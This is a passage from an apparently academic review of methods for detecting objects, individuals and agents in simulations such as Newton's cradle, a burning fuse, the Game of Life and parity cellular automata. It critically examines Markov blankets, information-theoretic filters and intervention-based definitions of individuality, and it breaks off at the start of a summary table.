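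Trying every possible labelling is out of the question. A single burn of the fuse, recorded at 200 points and 800 times, needs 160,000 labels. The program instead alternates between estimating the labels from the summaries and the summaries from the labels, and adjusts the model's parameters as it goes. This can end in different solutions, so Beck and Ramstead run the program at least ten times on each simulation and keep the run with the highest evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

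ELBO = E_q[ ln p(observations | labels, summaries, parameters) ] − KL( q ‖ prior )

Here q represents the program's estimates of the labels, summaries and parameters, with their uncertainty. As in Muppidi's objective, the first term rewards a close fit and the second is a penalty. The penalty here applies to estimates that are far from the model's prior assumptions, which favours simple descriptions.

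The zeros in M impose a blanket from the start, whereas Zarncke's test can reject a grouping that leaks more than its tolerance allows. To find out whether the data support a blanket, Beck and Ramstead would have to compare the model's score with that of a model without the zeros, and they don't report such a comparison. The equations also treat s and z alike, so the model would fit equally well if we swapped the labels "object" and "environment". We therefore can't use it to determine which side of a boundary is the object, let alone the agent.

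### Four worlds without agents

Beck and Ramstead tried the method on four simulations.

| World | Objects allowed | Main result | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle | 1 | swinging balls are the object, resting balls the environment | resting balls are the boundary between left and right |
| Burning fuse | 1 | flame is the object, its front and back the boundary | burnt part is the object, burning zone the boundary |
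| Lorenz attractor | 1 | one lobe is the object, the other the environment | none reported |
| Particle Lenia cell | 11 | 5 objects | none reported |

In Newton's cradle, five balls hang in a row, and when one ball swings into the others, the ball at the far end flies out. Beck and Ramstead displaced up to three balls at the start and added small random shifts to all five. An older method that looks for a fixed blanket in the forces between the balls finds one object, centred on the middle ball, however many balls they displace. The new method most often labels the swinging balls as the object, whichever side they are on. In this solution, a ball is part of the boundary only briefly, around a collision, so the boundary is empty most of the time. In the second most common solution, the resting balls form the boundary, and a swinging ball belongs to the environment on one side and to the object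 on the other.

Beck and Ramstead say that both solutions match how people see the cradle, either as one pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls. But people can also see it as five separate balls, which is what the simulation contains. The program couldn't return this answer because it had labels for only one object. Both solutions therefore merge balls that are separate in the simulation. Beck and Ramstead don't report which solution scored higher, although the score is supposed to decide between solutions.

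The fuse simulation was a response to a claim in Friston's 2013 article that a candle flame can't have a Markov blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. Like a glider in a cellular automaton, a flame on a fuse is a pattern that travels while its material stays in place. The program received the fuel, oxidiser and temperature at each point in 200 simulated burns, which included steady, fluctuating and dying flames. It labelled the burning zone as the object, and in one burn, the object disappeared when the flame went out. Oddly, the summary of the environment tracked the flame's position best, while the object's summary mainly tracked the release of heat.

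In some runs the program labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object and the burning zone as the boundary. Beck and Ramstead call these solutions less sensible, and the solutions also scored lower. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because the intuitive answer scored higher even though the score uses no information about human intuition. Error counts would make the evidence stronger. The simulator determines where fuel is burning at every moment, so Beck and Ramstead could have counted errors by checking each label against the simulation.

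The Lorenz attractor comes from a set of equations whose solution circles in one of two lobes and crosses to the other at irregular intervals. The program followed a single moving point and labelled it object in the left lobe, environment in the right lobe and boundary during the crossing. Labels cannot jump directly between object and environment, so once the two lobes have different labels, a boundary label has to appear between them. This makes the boundary less impressive than it looks. The labels also divide time instead of space, since with only one point the object and the environment never exist at the same moment.

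Particle Lenia is an artificial-life simulation in which particles attract or repel each other depending on their distance. In the version Beck and Ramstead used, a random soup turns into something like a cell with a nucleus and a membrane. Later the membrane grows rotating arms that resemble flagella, and the nucleus contracts. The program could use up to 11 objects and used five: the disordered soup, the simple membrane, the membrane with arms, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus. If each part of the cell should count as one object, the program wrongly split both the membrane and the nucleus in two. But Beck and Ramstead define a type of object by the statistics of its boundary, so they could argue that a part becomes a different type when it starts to behave differently. Without a list of correct objects, we can't tell from the simulation which count is right.

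None of the four worlds has a designated agent with a goal, so the tests concern objects and can't show whether the method detects agency. The method gives a flame the same label it would give the harbour's tug. Beck and Ramstead point out that if a blanket has separate inputs and outputs, its statistics determine a policy, but this sense of "policy" is so broad that it applies to the lighthouse lamp as much as to the tug. They also classify two systems as the same type if their boundaries behave identically, so *keep* and *swap* would be the same type of object despite their different wiring.

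The tests also leave out the case that Eisenstat and Demski had in mind, an object that chooses its direction by what it senses. The flame travels down the fuse, and nothing in the other worlds steers this way either. A gridworld could test this case, with the squares as the elements and a triangle that turns left or right depending on a signal. The designer would know which square the triangle occupied at every step and could count how often the program labelled that square as the object.

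### Intuition, parsimony and real boundaries

Beck and Ramstead judge their results by whether people would draw the same boundaries. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues doubt that a Markov blanket shows where a system's real boundary is. They distinguish two ideas that they think researchers confuse. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, belongs to a model and shows which variables a statistician can ignore. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a boundary in the world, such as a cell membrane. Inferring a Friston blanket from evidence for a Pearl blanket requires further assumptions.

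Their main example is Friston's soup. They object that he chose the number of inner particles himself, and that he built his matrix from chemical influence alone, although the particles also push each other around. The matrix therefore shows no influence from the closed particles, even though these still exert mechanical forces on their neighbours.

Another of their examples is the knee-jerk reflex. Both a command from the brain and a blow from a doctor's hammer can activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If we treat the brain's command as internal, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, which it influences, and the hammer, which also influences them, so the patient's "boundary" contains the doctor's hammer. If we treat the spinal neurons as internal instead, we get a different blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that finding a blanket isn't enough to detect an agent's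 boundary, because the blanket depends on which variables the modeller includes and which of them the modeller calls internal.

Beck and Ramstead agree that blankets alone don't pick out objects, since every element has one at every moment. They therefore choose among blankets by parsimony, preferring the labels that give the most compact description of the whole system. In their example, knowing that something is a proton lets us predict how it will interact with other things without thinking about the particles inside it. They add that the labels needn't have any metaphysical significance.

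This makes Beck and Ramstead's blankets modelling tools. Bruineberg and colleagues also describe parsimony as the usual standard for choosing a model, so the two sides hardly disagree on this question. Beck and Ramstead also claim to have settled whether the formalism can describe objects such as flames, and the fuse example supports this claim. It shows that a model with a moving blanket can describe a flame, which Friston did not think possible in 2013, but it doesn't show that the flame has a boundary independently of the model.

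The most compact description also depends on which descriptions the model allows. The program assumes that the summaries change linearly, and treats any other pattern of change as noise. It also assumes that the labels change independently of what the boundary is doing, although under the general theory they should depend on it. Beck and Ramstead warn that, as a result, the program can't be relied on for prediction, and that without new data its labels soon become equally probable. This is a problem because the labels are justified by helping us predict. A model that predicted better might produce different boundaries, just as Orseau and colleagues' conclusion about the triangle reversed when they allowed its goal to change.

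## Gliders and other patterns in cellular automata

Many patterns in cellular automata travel across cells that stay in place, like the flame on the fuse. Researchers have catalogued these patterns, so a test can compare a method's detections with a list of known patterns, which Particle Lenia lacked. The best known is the glider in the Game of Life, an automaton that the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970.

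The Game of Life runs on a square grid of cells that are on or off. An off cell comes on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. An on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off. All cells change at the same moment. Here is a glider on an otherwise empty grid:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
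###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

At step 0 the top cell has only one neighbour that is on, so it goes off. The empty square at the left of the second row has three, so it comes on. At every step two cells go off and two others come on, and after four steps the original shape is back, one square down and one to the right. No cell stays on throughout the four steps.

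An experimenter who puts this glider on a grid knows the rule, the state of every cell and the glider's position at every later step, at least until it hits something. *Atomic Gliders and Cellular Automata as Language Generators* (Fisman and Izsak, 2025) builds gliders into the rule itself, as single cells with a given symbol, velocity and behaviour in collisions. The paper uses these automata to study formal languages. With the same construction, someone testing a detector would also know exactly what happens in collisions, but knowing all this would not settle whether a glider is an agent.

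### Filters that highlight moving patterns

The main tests used simpler automata with a single row of cells. In an elementary cellular automaton, a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of states, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Rule 110's outputs for the combinations 111, 110, 101 and so on down to 000 are 01101110, which is the number 110 written in binary and gives the rule its name. From a random start, rule 110 develops a regular, repeating background with gliders moving across it. Researchers call such structures particles, and had already catalogued the particles of several rules using filters they built by hand for each rule.

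Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues (2005), in *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems*, wanted a filter that needs no such preparation. It starts from the cells that could have influenced a given cell: three of them one step earlier, five two steps earlier and seven three steps earlier. These make up the cell's past light cone. The filter then puts two pasts in the same group, called a causal state, if the data show no significant difference between the futures that follow them. The local statistical complexity of a point is the number of bits needed to record its causal state:

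C = −log2 Pr(causal state at that point)

Suppose the background goes through seven equally common causal states that together cover 98% of all points. Each has a probability of 0.14, so a background point scores 2.8 bits. A state that occurs only inside particles, at one point in a thousand, scores 10 bits. The filter therefore highlights the rare states among those that matter for prediction. Early in a run of rule 110, when particles are still common, the background looks complex too. The contrast improves as particles collide and disappear.

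Shalizi and colleagues report that their automatic filter makes particles stand out clearly in rules 110 and 54. The best evidence that it works is a particle in rule 54 that is hard to see in the raw picture because it is only a shift in the rhythm of the background. An earlier hand-built filter had found this particle, and the automatic filter found it again without any information about the rule. Rules 22 and 146 serve as a control. Both look disordered, but rule 146 contains regions separated by walls, while rule 22 has no known structure, and the filter shows this difference.

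Their second filter, local sensitivity, requires interventions. It changes a small patch of cells, runs the automaton for a number of steps and measures how much the outcome differs. Changes to the background of rule 110 quickly disappear or stay confined, while changes to a particle usually have lasting effects. The walls in rule 146 have high complexity but low sensitivity, because events on either side determine where they go. Sensitivity is closer to agency than complexity is, since it separates structures that drive others from those that are driven. But a structure can have high sensitivity without being an agent, as the harbour's lighthouse lamp would if the ferries steered by it. And in automata whose rule depends only on whether a sum of cells is odd or even, every point is equally sensitive, so the filter can't pick out any structures.

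In rule 110, the correlation between the two filters' scores is only 0.014. Shalizi and colleagues take this as a sign that the filters give different information, and the two may well pick out different parts of the same particle. But the paper compares only pictures, which don't show how many particles each filter missed. It gives no detection rates, although the catalogues could have been used to count hits and false alarms.

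### Information that travels with a glider

Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, tested an old conjecture that particles carry information from one part of an automaton to another. Their measure, local transfer entropy, is the information that a neighbour provides about a cell's next state beyond what the cell's own last k states provide. In the version that also takes the other neighbour into account, it is

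t = log2 [ p(next state | own past, other neighbour, source) / p(next state | own past, other neighbour) ]

The source is the neighbour under study. In an elementary automaton, the current states of a cell and its two neighbours determine the cell's next state, so the probability in the numerator is always 1. The measure is therefore how surprising the next state would be to someone who couldn't see the source.

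At one point on the edge of a glider moving right, the cell's actual next state has a probability of 0.038 given only the cell's past and its right neighbour. The transfer from the left neighbour is log2(1/0.038), or 4.7 bits. Elsewhere, a cell with the same past and right neighbour continues the background pattern, which has a probability of 0.96, so the transfer is only 0.06 bits. In this situation, a glider arrives about one time in 26, and the left neighbour indicates whether it will. Even the smaller transfer conveys that no glider is coming. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation*, a later account (2008), accordingly describes particles as the dominant carriers of information in these automata but not the only ones.

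Lizier and colleagues ran each rule on 10,000 cells from random starts and recorded 600 steps. The result depends heavily on k, the number of a cell's past states that the measure uses. With k = 1, the usual choice at the time, the gliders of rule 110 are no easier to see than in the raw picture, but they appear at k = 6. In a background that repeats every p steps, an observer needs at most p − 1 past states to predict a cell. The background of rule 110 repeats every seven steps, so six past states are enough. With a shorter history, the measure counts some information as coming from the neighbours when the cell's own past would have provided it.

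Longer histories should be more accurate, but they need more data. At k = 16 there are 262,144 combinations of a cell's past and its two neighbours, so the six million recorded points would provide about 23 examples of each if all were equally common. The highlighted area also shrinks to the gliders' leading edges, and a glider that stays in one place disappears from the picture because its cells repeat and can be predicted from their own pasts. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes the old conjecture that moving gliders transmit information while static ones store it, which would explain why a filter for transfer finds only moving gliders. The same filter would probably miss an agent that is waiting motionless, such as a cat at a mousehole.

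The measure also highlights the boundaries between regions in rule 18. In rule 22, it shows a lot of transfer but no coherent structure. Lizier and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier results, but their source for the absence of structure is Shalizi and colleagues' paper, which also used a filter. Both filters may be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than a proof that rule 22 has no particles would be.

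### Whether a glider is more than its cells

A filter scores points and leaves it to the viewer to join them into objects. Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, scores whole groups of cells by effective information, the measure behind causal emergence, but calculates it for one particular state instead of averaging over all of them. For a deterministic rule, it is

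ei = log2 (number of possible inputs / number of inputs that give this output)

In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on nine cells, which have 512 possible combinations. Of these, 140 turn the cell on or keep it on, so an on cell has an effective information of log2(512/140), or 1.87 bits. An off cell has 0.46 bits, because the other 372 combinations lead to it.

Excess information is the effective information of the whole minus the summed effective information of its parts. The parts come from the division that loses the least information, after adjusting for their size. Suppose a cell comes on if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. Its state rules out two of the four input combinations, which is 1 bit, but reveals nothing about either input alone, so the excess is 1 bit. Suppose instead that two cells each come on only if A and B are both on, and both cells are off. Together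 they rule out one of the four combinations, which is 0.42 bits. Balduzzi's method evaluates each input separately and treats the missing one as fresh noise for each cell, which gives 0.28 bits per input. The excess is −0.14 bits because the second cell repeats the first.

Balduzzi finds that gliders have positive excess information, blank patches of grid have negative excess information, and groups of cells too far apart to interact have none. Effective information also tracks a glider's path. When a glider is in a given 3-by-3 square, effective information is highest for the square the glider must have occupied 20 steps earlier, five cells back along the diagonal. A 3-by-3 square has 512 possible states, but these have only five distinct effects on a distant square, one for each of the glider's four phases and one shared by all the states whose patterns never reach it.

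That result is elegant because Balduzzi didn't build the glider's four phases into the method. However, the comparisons are easy. A blank patch is about as unlike a glider as anything on the grid, and the examples don't include a block, which is a square of four cells that stay on. The examples also start from squares that Balduzzi chose, so they test how well the method evaluates a given grouping more than how well it finds one. Balduzzi calls the resulting definition of emergence provisional and admits that a large automaton has too many possible groupings to search.

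### What a glider can encounter

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer studied the glider in two articles from 2014. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Martin Biehl's thesis, calls this work one of the most complete attempts at a formal definition of an agent. Beer began with the idea, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, that a living thing is a network of processes that keep producing one another. He looked for such closed networks in the glider, the block and the blinker (a row of three cells that keeps turning by 90 degrees), and derived each pattern's boundary from its network. His criteria were informal. Biehl thinks they could become a general definition, but only after someone decides how to treat patterns that briefly lose their closure or turn into something else.

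The second article is about the glider's "cognitive domain", roughly the encounters it can survive and how they affect it. For example, if a single on cell is added at step 0, two squares above the glider's top cell, the extra cell goes off at the next step and the glider continues as before. If the extra cell is instead two squares to the right of the on cell in the glider's second row, two additional cells come on at step 1, and by step 4 the whole grid is empty.

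In this approach, a pattern perceives its surroundings if different surroundings affect it differently. By this definition, a harbour buoy perceives waves. Kenton and colleagues would also require a policy that changes when actions have new consequences. A glider has no such policy. It follows the same rule as the rest of the grid, so the same surroundings always have the same effect on it.

### Patterns whose parts make one another likely

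When a glider hits another pattern, it can be unclear whether the same glider survives. For example, a glider that comes out of a collision between two gliders could be one of the originals or a new one. Biehl's thesis points out that filters can't determine which because they process each moment separately, though it adds that their inventors didn't design them to detect entities.

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, evaluate patterns that extend through time as well as space. They argue that any representation of agents must allow for metabolism, movement and "counterfactual variation", meaning that an agent might have been somewhere else, or made of other parts, if events had gone differently. Eisenstat's ferry, which goes to one quay in clear weather and another in fog, is an example. Biehl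 and colleagues tried the idea on a small Game of Life grid and call the results preliminary.

The thesis develops the idea into a measure called complete local integration. A pattern is a list of particular cells with their states at particular times. For any way of dividing it into parts, one calculates

log2 [ p(whole pattern) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ]

and complete local integration is the lowest value over all divisions. If it is positive, every part of the pattern makes the rest more probable. Biehl's motivation is that half an organism is much rarer than a whole one.

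The measure also selects patterns that look wrong. One world in the thesis has two independent cells that never change. Suppose each is on or off with equal probability. The pattern "the first cell is on at steps 0, 1 and 2" has a probability of 1/2, and so does each of its parts. Dividing it in two gives log2(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit, and dividing it in three gives 2 bits. The lowest value is 1 bit, so the pattern counts as an entity. A pattern that contains both cells scores 0, so the measure correctly keeps the two apart. But "off at steps 0, 1 and 2" also scores 1 bit, so a cell that is off counts as an entity too. "On at steps 0 and 2" also scores 1 bit, although it skips step 1. Over three steps, this one cell yields four overlapping entities.

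Biehl accepts that some entities, such as soap bubbles, are not agents. Finding four entities where an observer sees at most one is a different problem, because it affects a detector's count. The method also requires a lot of computation. A glider's five on cells over four steps form a pattern of 20 elements, and testing this single candidate means considering about 52 trillion ways to divide it.

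Getting from an entity to an agent also requires definitions of action and perception, and of goals. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) addresses how anything can act in an automaton whose rule already determines everything, and defines action and perception for whatever set of patterns one has chosen as entities. That choice is largely separate, so the definitions can't correct a bad one. The thesis leaves goals undefined. The automaton's rule contains no reference to the corner of the grid, even though a glider that always moves down and to the right would be easy to describe as heading there.

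### Gliders that random starts never produce

Shalizi et al. and Lizier et al. both took their test data from random starts, which limits the test to patterns that tend to form by themselves. Work on the 262,144 "life-like" rules, which resemble the Game of Life but use other numbers of neighbours, made it clearer how much this can leave out. Each rule lists the neighbour counts at which an off cell comes on (B, for birth) and those at which an on cell stays on (S, for survival). The Game of Life is B3/S23.

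Cohen (2026), in *Rule-table structure of life-like cellular automata*, tried every starting shape that fits in a 3-by-3 square under every rule and found that 424 rules support a glider that repeats within 16 steps. For 33 of these rules, no glider appeared in 325 trials of 1,000 steps each, which used 25 random starting grids at each of 13 densities. When Cohen placed the glider on an empty grid under these 33 rules, it travelled steadily. One example is B3/S2458, which supports the same glider as the Game of Life.

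A grid of 128 by 128 squares with 30% of the cells on should contain a given 3-by-3 shape with five on cells about ten times on average, so the rarity of the starting shape isn't the reason. But the shape has a border of empty squares around it in only about one grid in 30, and even then the rest of the grid soon interferes. In 22 of the 33 rules almost everything dies out, so a glider has nothing to form from. In the other 11 the grid fills up and leaves no empty space for a glider to cross.

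Cohen found no gliders in 325 trials, and presents this as an estimate, not a proof. If the trials were alike, the result would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one trial in a hundred produces a glider. Elsewhere, Cohen detects moving patterns with an index of how well a run matches a shifted copy of itself, after checking the index on a planted Conway glider. If the 325 trials used the same index, it might have missed a lone glider in a crowded grid.

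A test set from random starts would contain no gliders for these 33 rules, so a detector that couldn't recognise them would not be penalised. Planting known patterns avoids this and fixes their positions, so that one can count misses. Counting false detections requires rules without gliders. Cohen's search covers all 512 rules in which B and S are the same list, and none supports a glider from a 3-by-3 start, although 36 support one from a 4-by-4 start. B23/S3 is a closer match for the Game of Life, with the two lists swapped. It responds to changes in single cells as often as the original and has equally many conditions that leave a cell on, but it supports no glider of this size. Running a detector on both rules would help to show whether it responds to gliders or just to activity.

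## Copies that split in a parity cellular automaton

A glider replaces all its cells within four steps but keeps its shape, so its identity can't lie in the cells. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) propose that an individual is anything that carries information from its own past into its future. They want a measure that a visitor to another planet could use without knowing whether life there has membranes.

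They divide the measured variables into a system S and an environment E. With a prime for the value at the next step, their three main scores are

A* = I(S′; S)

A = I(S′; S | E)

nC = I(S′; E | S)

where I is mutual information. Organismal individuality, A*, is how much the system's present state helps to predict its next one. Colonial individuality, A, is how much it helps someone who already knows the environment's state, which is the same as Bertschinger and colleagues' autonomy score with m = 1. Environmental determination, nC, is how much the environment's state helps someone who already knows the system's.

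The table gives the scores, in bits, for four invented systems. Each system is either on or off and starts on in half of the recordings.

| What the system does | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies a random environment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Comes on if exactly one of itself and a random environment is on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies an environment that stays the same throughout a recording | 1 | 0 | 0 |

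If the first system flips by mistake in one step out of ten, its A* and A fall to 0.53 bits. The last system, which could be a sign showing whether the port is open, gets the full organismal score although it only copies its environment. Krakauer and colleagues find a similar pattern in one of their own examples and interpret it as a system that has adapted to its environment.

A bigger problem for detection is that A* and A never fall when variables are added to the system, so the whole harbour scores at least as high as either ferry. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that finding exact boundaries would need a penalty for size, and they leave the algorithm to future work. The number of candidate boundaries is manageable in small systems. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* gives it as 2^n − 2 for n variables, which is 65,534 for the harbour's sixteen columns.

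Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, had to correct A* for the number of species in each group when they calculated it for a simulated ecosystem. Up to 1,024 species help or harm one another, reproduce and mutate. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each mutation rate. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species. In a useful control, the researchers made all species interact with the same strength, and groups of more than two no longer stood out. But the simulation defines no groups in advance, so there is no ground truth to show whether six species whose present state predicts their joint future are one individual or just a stable community.

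### Two things with the same content

Suppose two patterns on a grid retain the same nine random bits. A* is 9 bits for one pattern and for both together, since the second adds no new information. It is also 9 bits for a composite of the left part of one pattern and the right part of the other. Information about content therefore doesn't distinguish the two patterns from each other or from the composite.

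*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026), a preprint dated 24 November, starts from this problem and proposes disturbing one copy to see whether the other changes. According to its declaration, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text under Doubrovinski's direction. That is a good reason to check the main argument by hand, which is possible for much of it.

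A window is a set of cells at a particular step. A link connects a window to one at the next step if every cell in the new window depends on a cell in the old one, and every cell in the old window influences a cell in the new one. For some links, we need little extra information to work out either window's content from the other's. Such links alone don't identify anything, because an empty window that drifts across an empty grid has them too.

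The definitions therefore add experiments in which an experimenter overwrites a window with different contents. The window transmits to a later window if, for at least three quarters of all possible contents, we can work out from the later window what the experimenter wrote. It is separated from the later window if, for at least three quarters of all possible contents, we can work out almost nothing from the later window about what the experimenter wrote. A lineage is a series of windows with cheap links in which every window transmits to all later ones. Two lineages belong to the same individual for as long as one can still transmit to the other, directly or through other lineages.

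Doubrovinski applies this to the ship of Theseus, whose owner replaces the planks one by one and builds a second ship from the old ones. A disturbance to the ship before the work starts affects both later ships. Afterwards, damage to one does not affect the other. The ship has therefore split into two individuals, and the definitions do not determine which is the original.

In symbols, K(x | y) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x given y, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives y. If v and v′ are the contents of two linked windows, the link costs

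max( K(v | v′), K(v′ | v) )

Let d be what the experimenter writes, r the content of the later window, and z everything outside the disturbed window, together with the rule and the times. At a threshold of k bits, the conditions are

K(d | r, z) ≤ k for transmission

I(d : r | z) ≤ k for separation

where I(d : r | z) is the number of bits by which knowing r shortens the description of d. For transmission, a program of at most k bits must also be able to locate the later window from z. Otherwise one could put together a "descendant" from cells scattered all over the grid.

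### The parity rule

In the automaton that Doubrovinski analyses, a cell's next state is the sum modulo 2 of its neighbours above, below, left and right. In other words, the cell comes on if an odd number of these four are on, and its own state doesn't count. A single live cell develops like this:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2
.....    .....    ..#..
.....    ..#..    .....
..#..    .#.#.    #...#
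.....    ..#..    .....
.....    .....    ..#..
```

At step 1 four cells are on, and each contributes to its four neighbours, for a total of sixteen contributions. The centre receives four and each of the four diagonal cells receives two. These are even numbers, so all five cells are off at step 2. The remaining four contributions go one each to the cells two places directly above, below, left and right of the centre, which turn on.

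The same calculation works for whole patterns. Write R, L, U and D for shifting everything one square right, left, up or down. One step of the rule is R + L + U + D, and two steps are the square of this sum. The square contains every mixed product twice, for example RU and UR, and twice anything is zero modulo 2. What remains is

(R + L + U + D)² = R² + L² + U² + D²

Squaring again gives four shifts by four cells, then by eight, and so on. If we start this rule with the five-cell shape of Conway's glider, there are four exact copies after 4 steps, each four cells from the original position. After 8 steps there are again four. Four steps later, at step 12, each of those has been replaced by four copies, so there are sixteen. After 16 steps only four are left, because the others have cancelled out. The number of matching patterns an observer counts therefore depends on when they look.

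### Four individuals by step q

Doubrovinski's theorem concerns a parent that fits in a square of q by q cells. It follows four windows of the same size, which start at the parent and move right, left, up and down by one square per step. From step q at the latest, these windows are four separate individuals. The result holds for every threshold k with

c ≤ k < q² − c′

where c and c′ are constants that don't depend on the parent.

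This works for two reasons. First, each moving window always contains all the information about the parent, even when it isn't an exact copy. Suppose the parent has a and b in its top row and c and d below. After one step, the right column of the window that moves right contains b and d, and its left column contains a + d and c + b. We can recover a and c by subtracting d from the first sum and b from the second. In larger squares the same method recovers the parent column by column, starting from the outside.

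A disturbance also travels at most one square per step. For a parent of three by three cells, the nearest cells of the right-hand and upper windows are two moves apart at step 3. If someone disturbs the right-hand window then, the disturbance can approach the upper window by one square per step, but the upper window moves away just as fast, so the disturbance never reaches it. Windows that move in opposite directions are even further apart.

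If the threshold k is too small, no program is short enough to describe how a window moves. If k is above about q², the extra information is enough to describe the entire disturbance, so every window counts as transmitting to every other one and the four individuals merge. For a parent of 100 by 100 cells, these limits are about 10,000 bits apart. For a three-by-three parent, q² is only 9 bits, and the preprint doesn't estimate the constants, so the theorem may not apply to so small a pattern at any threshold.

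The number four is also partly built into the theorem, which considers four chosen lineages and so can't return more than four individuals. Of the sixteen glider shapes at step 12, it counts only the outermost four. Doubrovinski conjectures that considering all suitable lineages would still give four, but hasn't proved it. The preprint does prove that at large powers of two, every descendant window lies mostly in one of the four moving windows. A descendant window must by definition be connected and close to the smallest possible size. Without the connectedness requirement, a composite of half of the right-hand copy and half of the left-hand copy would qualify, since it contains the whole parent.

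A few calculations support the conjecture. Doubrovinski's program counted the four-by-four windows from which one could recover a four-by-four parent. At nine of the twelve steps it checked, there were exactly four, one in each direction. At steps 12 and 20 there were sixteen, as with the glider shape, and at step 1 the four windows still overlapped.

The theorem makes no assumption about the parent's content, so even a blank square on an empty grid splits into four blank individuals by step q. Doubrovinski proves the related result that under this rule no square is better insulated from its surroundings than any other of the same size. If used to detect things that an observer would notice, the definition would therefore produce many false alarms here. Some regions might stand out under a rule with membranes that repair themselves, but constructing such a rule remains an open problem.

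### Identical recordings, different individuals

Doubrovinski also proves that no amount of observation can replace the disturbances. The proof uses two automata, each a single row of cells with an upper and a lower layer. The upper layer never changes in either automaton. The lower layer never changes in the first, but moves one cell to the right at every step in the second. Both start with two copies of a pattern in the upper layer and nothing in the lower one. Moving an empty layer has no effect, so the two recordings are identical however long they run.

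Now an experimenter overwrites both layers of the left copy. In the first automaton, this never affects the right copy. In the second, whatever the experimenter wrote in the lower layer eventually arrives there. The copies are therefore separated in the first automaton but not in the second. (They don't clearly form one individual in the second either. Only half of the disturbance arrives, which isn't enough for transmission unless the threshold is about as large as the number of cells in the pattern.)

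A detector that only observes must give the same answer for both automata, so by this definition it is wrong about at least one. Zarncke's identical solar panels and Déletang and colleagues' leader and imitator are earlier examples of the same limit. The result depends on a connection that carries nothing throughout the recording. If a stray bit occasionally appeared in the lower layer, an observer who watched long enough would see it move. Observation may therefore do better in noisy systems than the theorem suggests.

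Knowing which disturbances have an effect isn't enough either. In another pair of automata, each cell holds several bits. One automaton moves each cell's full content to the right, while the other moves only its parity, a single bit that shows whether the number of ones is odd. From a suitable starting state, both produce the same recording, and disturbances have effects in the same places. But if ten cells hold eight bits each, the second automaton preserves only 10 of the 80 bits that an experimenter writes. Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 1 would draw the same arrows between cells for both automata, because it records only whether a change makes a difference.

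In a companion preprint dated one day later, *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) applies the same reasoning to reproduction. One machine might build its offspring from a stored description, while another copies its own parts. Their family histories can look identical as long as nothing breaks. But if an experimenter damages the parent's parts and leaves the stored description alone, the first machine still produces intact offspring, while the second passes on the damage.

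### From the definition to a detector

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but Doubrovinski shows that counting gives nearly the same result for transmission and separation. The later window completely identifies the disturbance if every disturbance leads to different content there, and gives no information about it if they all lead to the same content. Under the parity rule, linear algebra can do the counting. Under most other rules, an experimenter would have to sample, since a window of ten by ten cells has 2^100 possible contents. Link costs and the search for descendant windows still depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so a working detector would need approximations for both.

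*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) uses a simpler experiment, which flips one cell and records which cells differ later. In a deterministic automaton, a later cell carries exactly 1 bit about the flip if it differs and none if it doesn't. The researchers tried this on 2,000 pairs of elementary rules, with one rule inside a small region and the other around it. The method is practical, but they specified the region themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can find one.

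Doubrovinski compares the new definitions with four other approaches, including that of Krakauer and colleagues, on seven conditions, such as telling copies apart, allowing a complete change of material, and representing splits and mergers. The new definitions meet all seven, but Doubrovinski designed them to do so and calls the entries for the other approaches provisional. The comparison leaves out Beck and Ramstead's moving boundaries and Biehl's patterns in space and time, both of which allow for a change of material.

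The theorem shows what the definition implies for one rule, the parity rule, but nobody has run a detector on that rule. The calculations for small parents don't test a detector, because they start from a parent whose position is already known. The parity rule would still make a good test, because the test's designer can work out where every copy is at every step and which disturbances can reach it, and could use this to count the detector's merges and false alarms.

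Even a detector that passed would have found individuals, which needn't be agents. The blank squares have no goals, and the copies don't cause their own copying. In the companion preprint, Doubrovinski requires that a self-reproducer's copying stop when an experimenter removes its machinery, and calls this condition "agency". The parity rule copies whatever is left just as well, so no pattern meets the condition. LuValle and colleagues show that measuring the effects of disturbances isn't enough to identify agents either, by constructing controllers with identical information scores but opposite results. For example, suppose one switch turns a heater on when the room is cold and another turns it on when the room is warm. Both respond equally reliably to the thermometer, but only the first keeps the room comfortable.

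## What the tests have in common and what they cannot validate

The experimenters in the nine main tests gave their detectors very different amounts of help and determined the right answer in different ways. In the table, a candidate system is "given" if the experimenter specified which part of the world the detector had to assess.

| Test | Candidate system | Source of the truth | Interventions | Negative controls | Goal recovered |
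|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered triangle | given | experimenter's reading of each path | no | circling, wall-following and random paths | yes, from a list of four |
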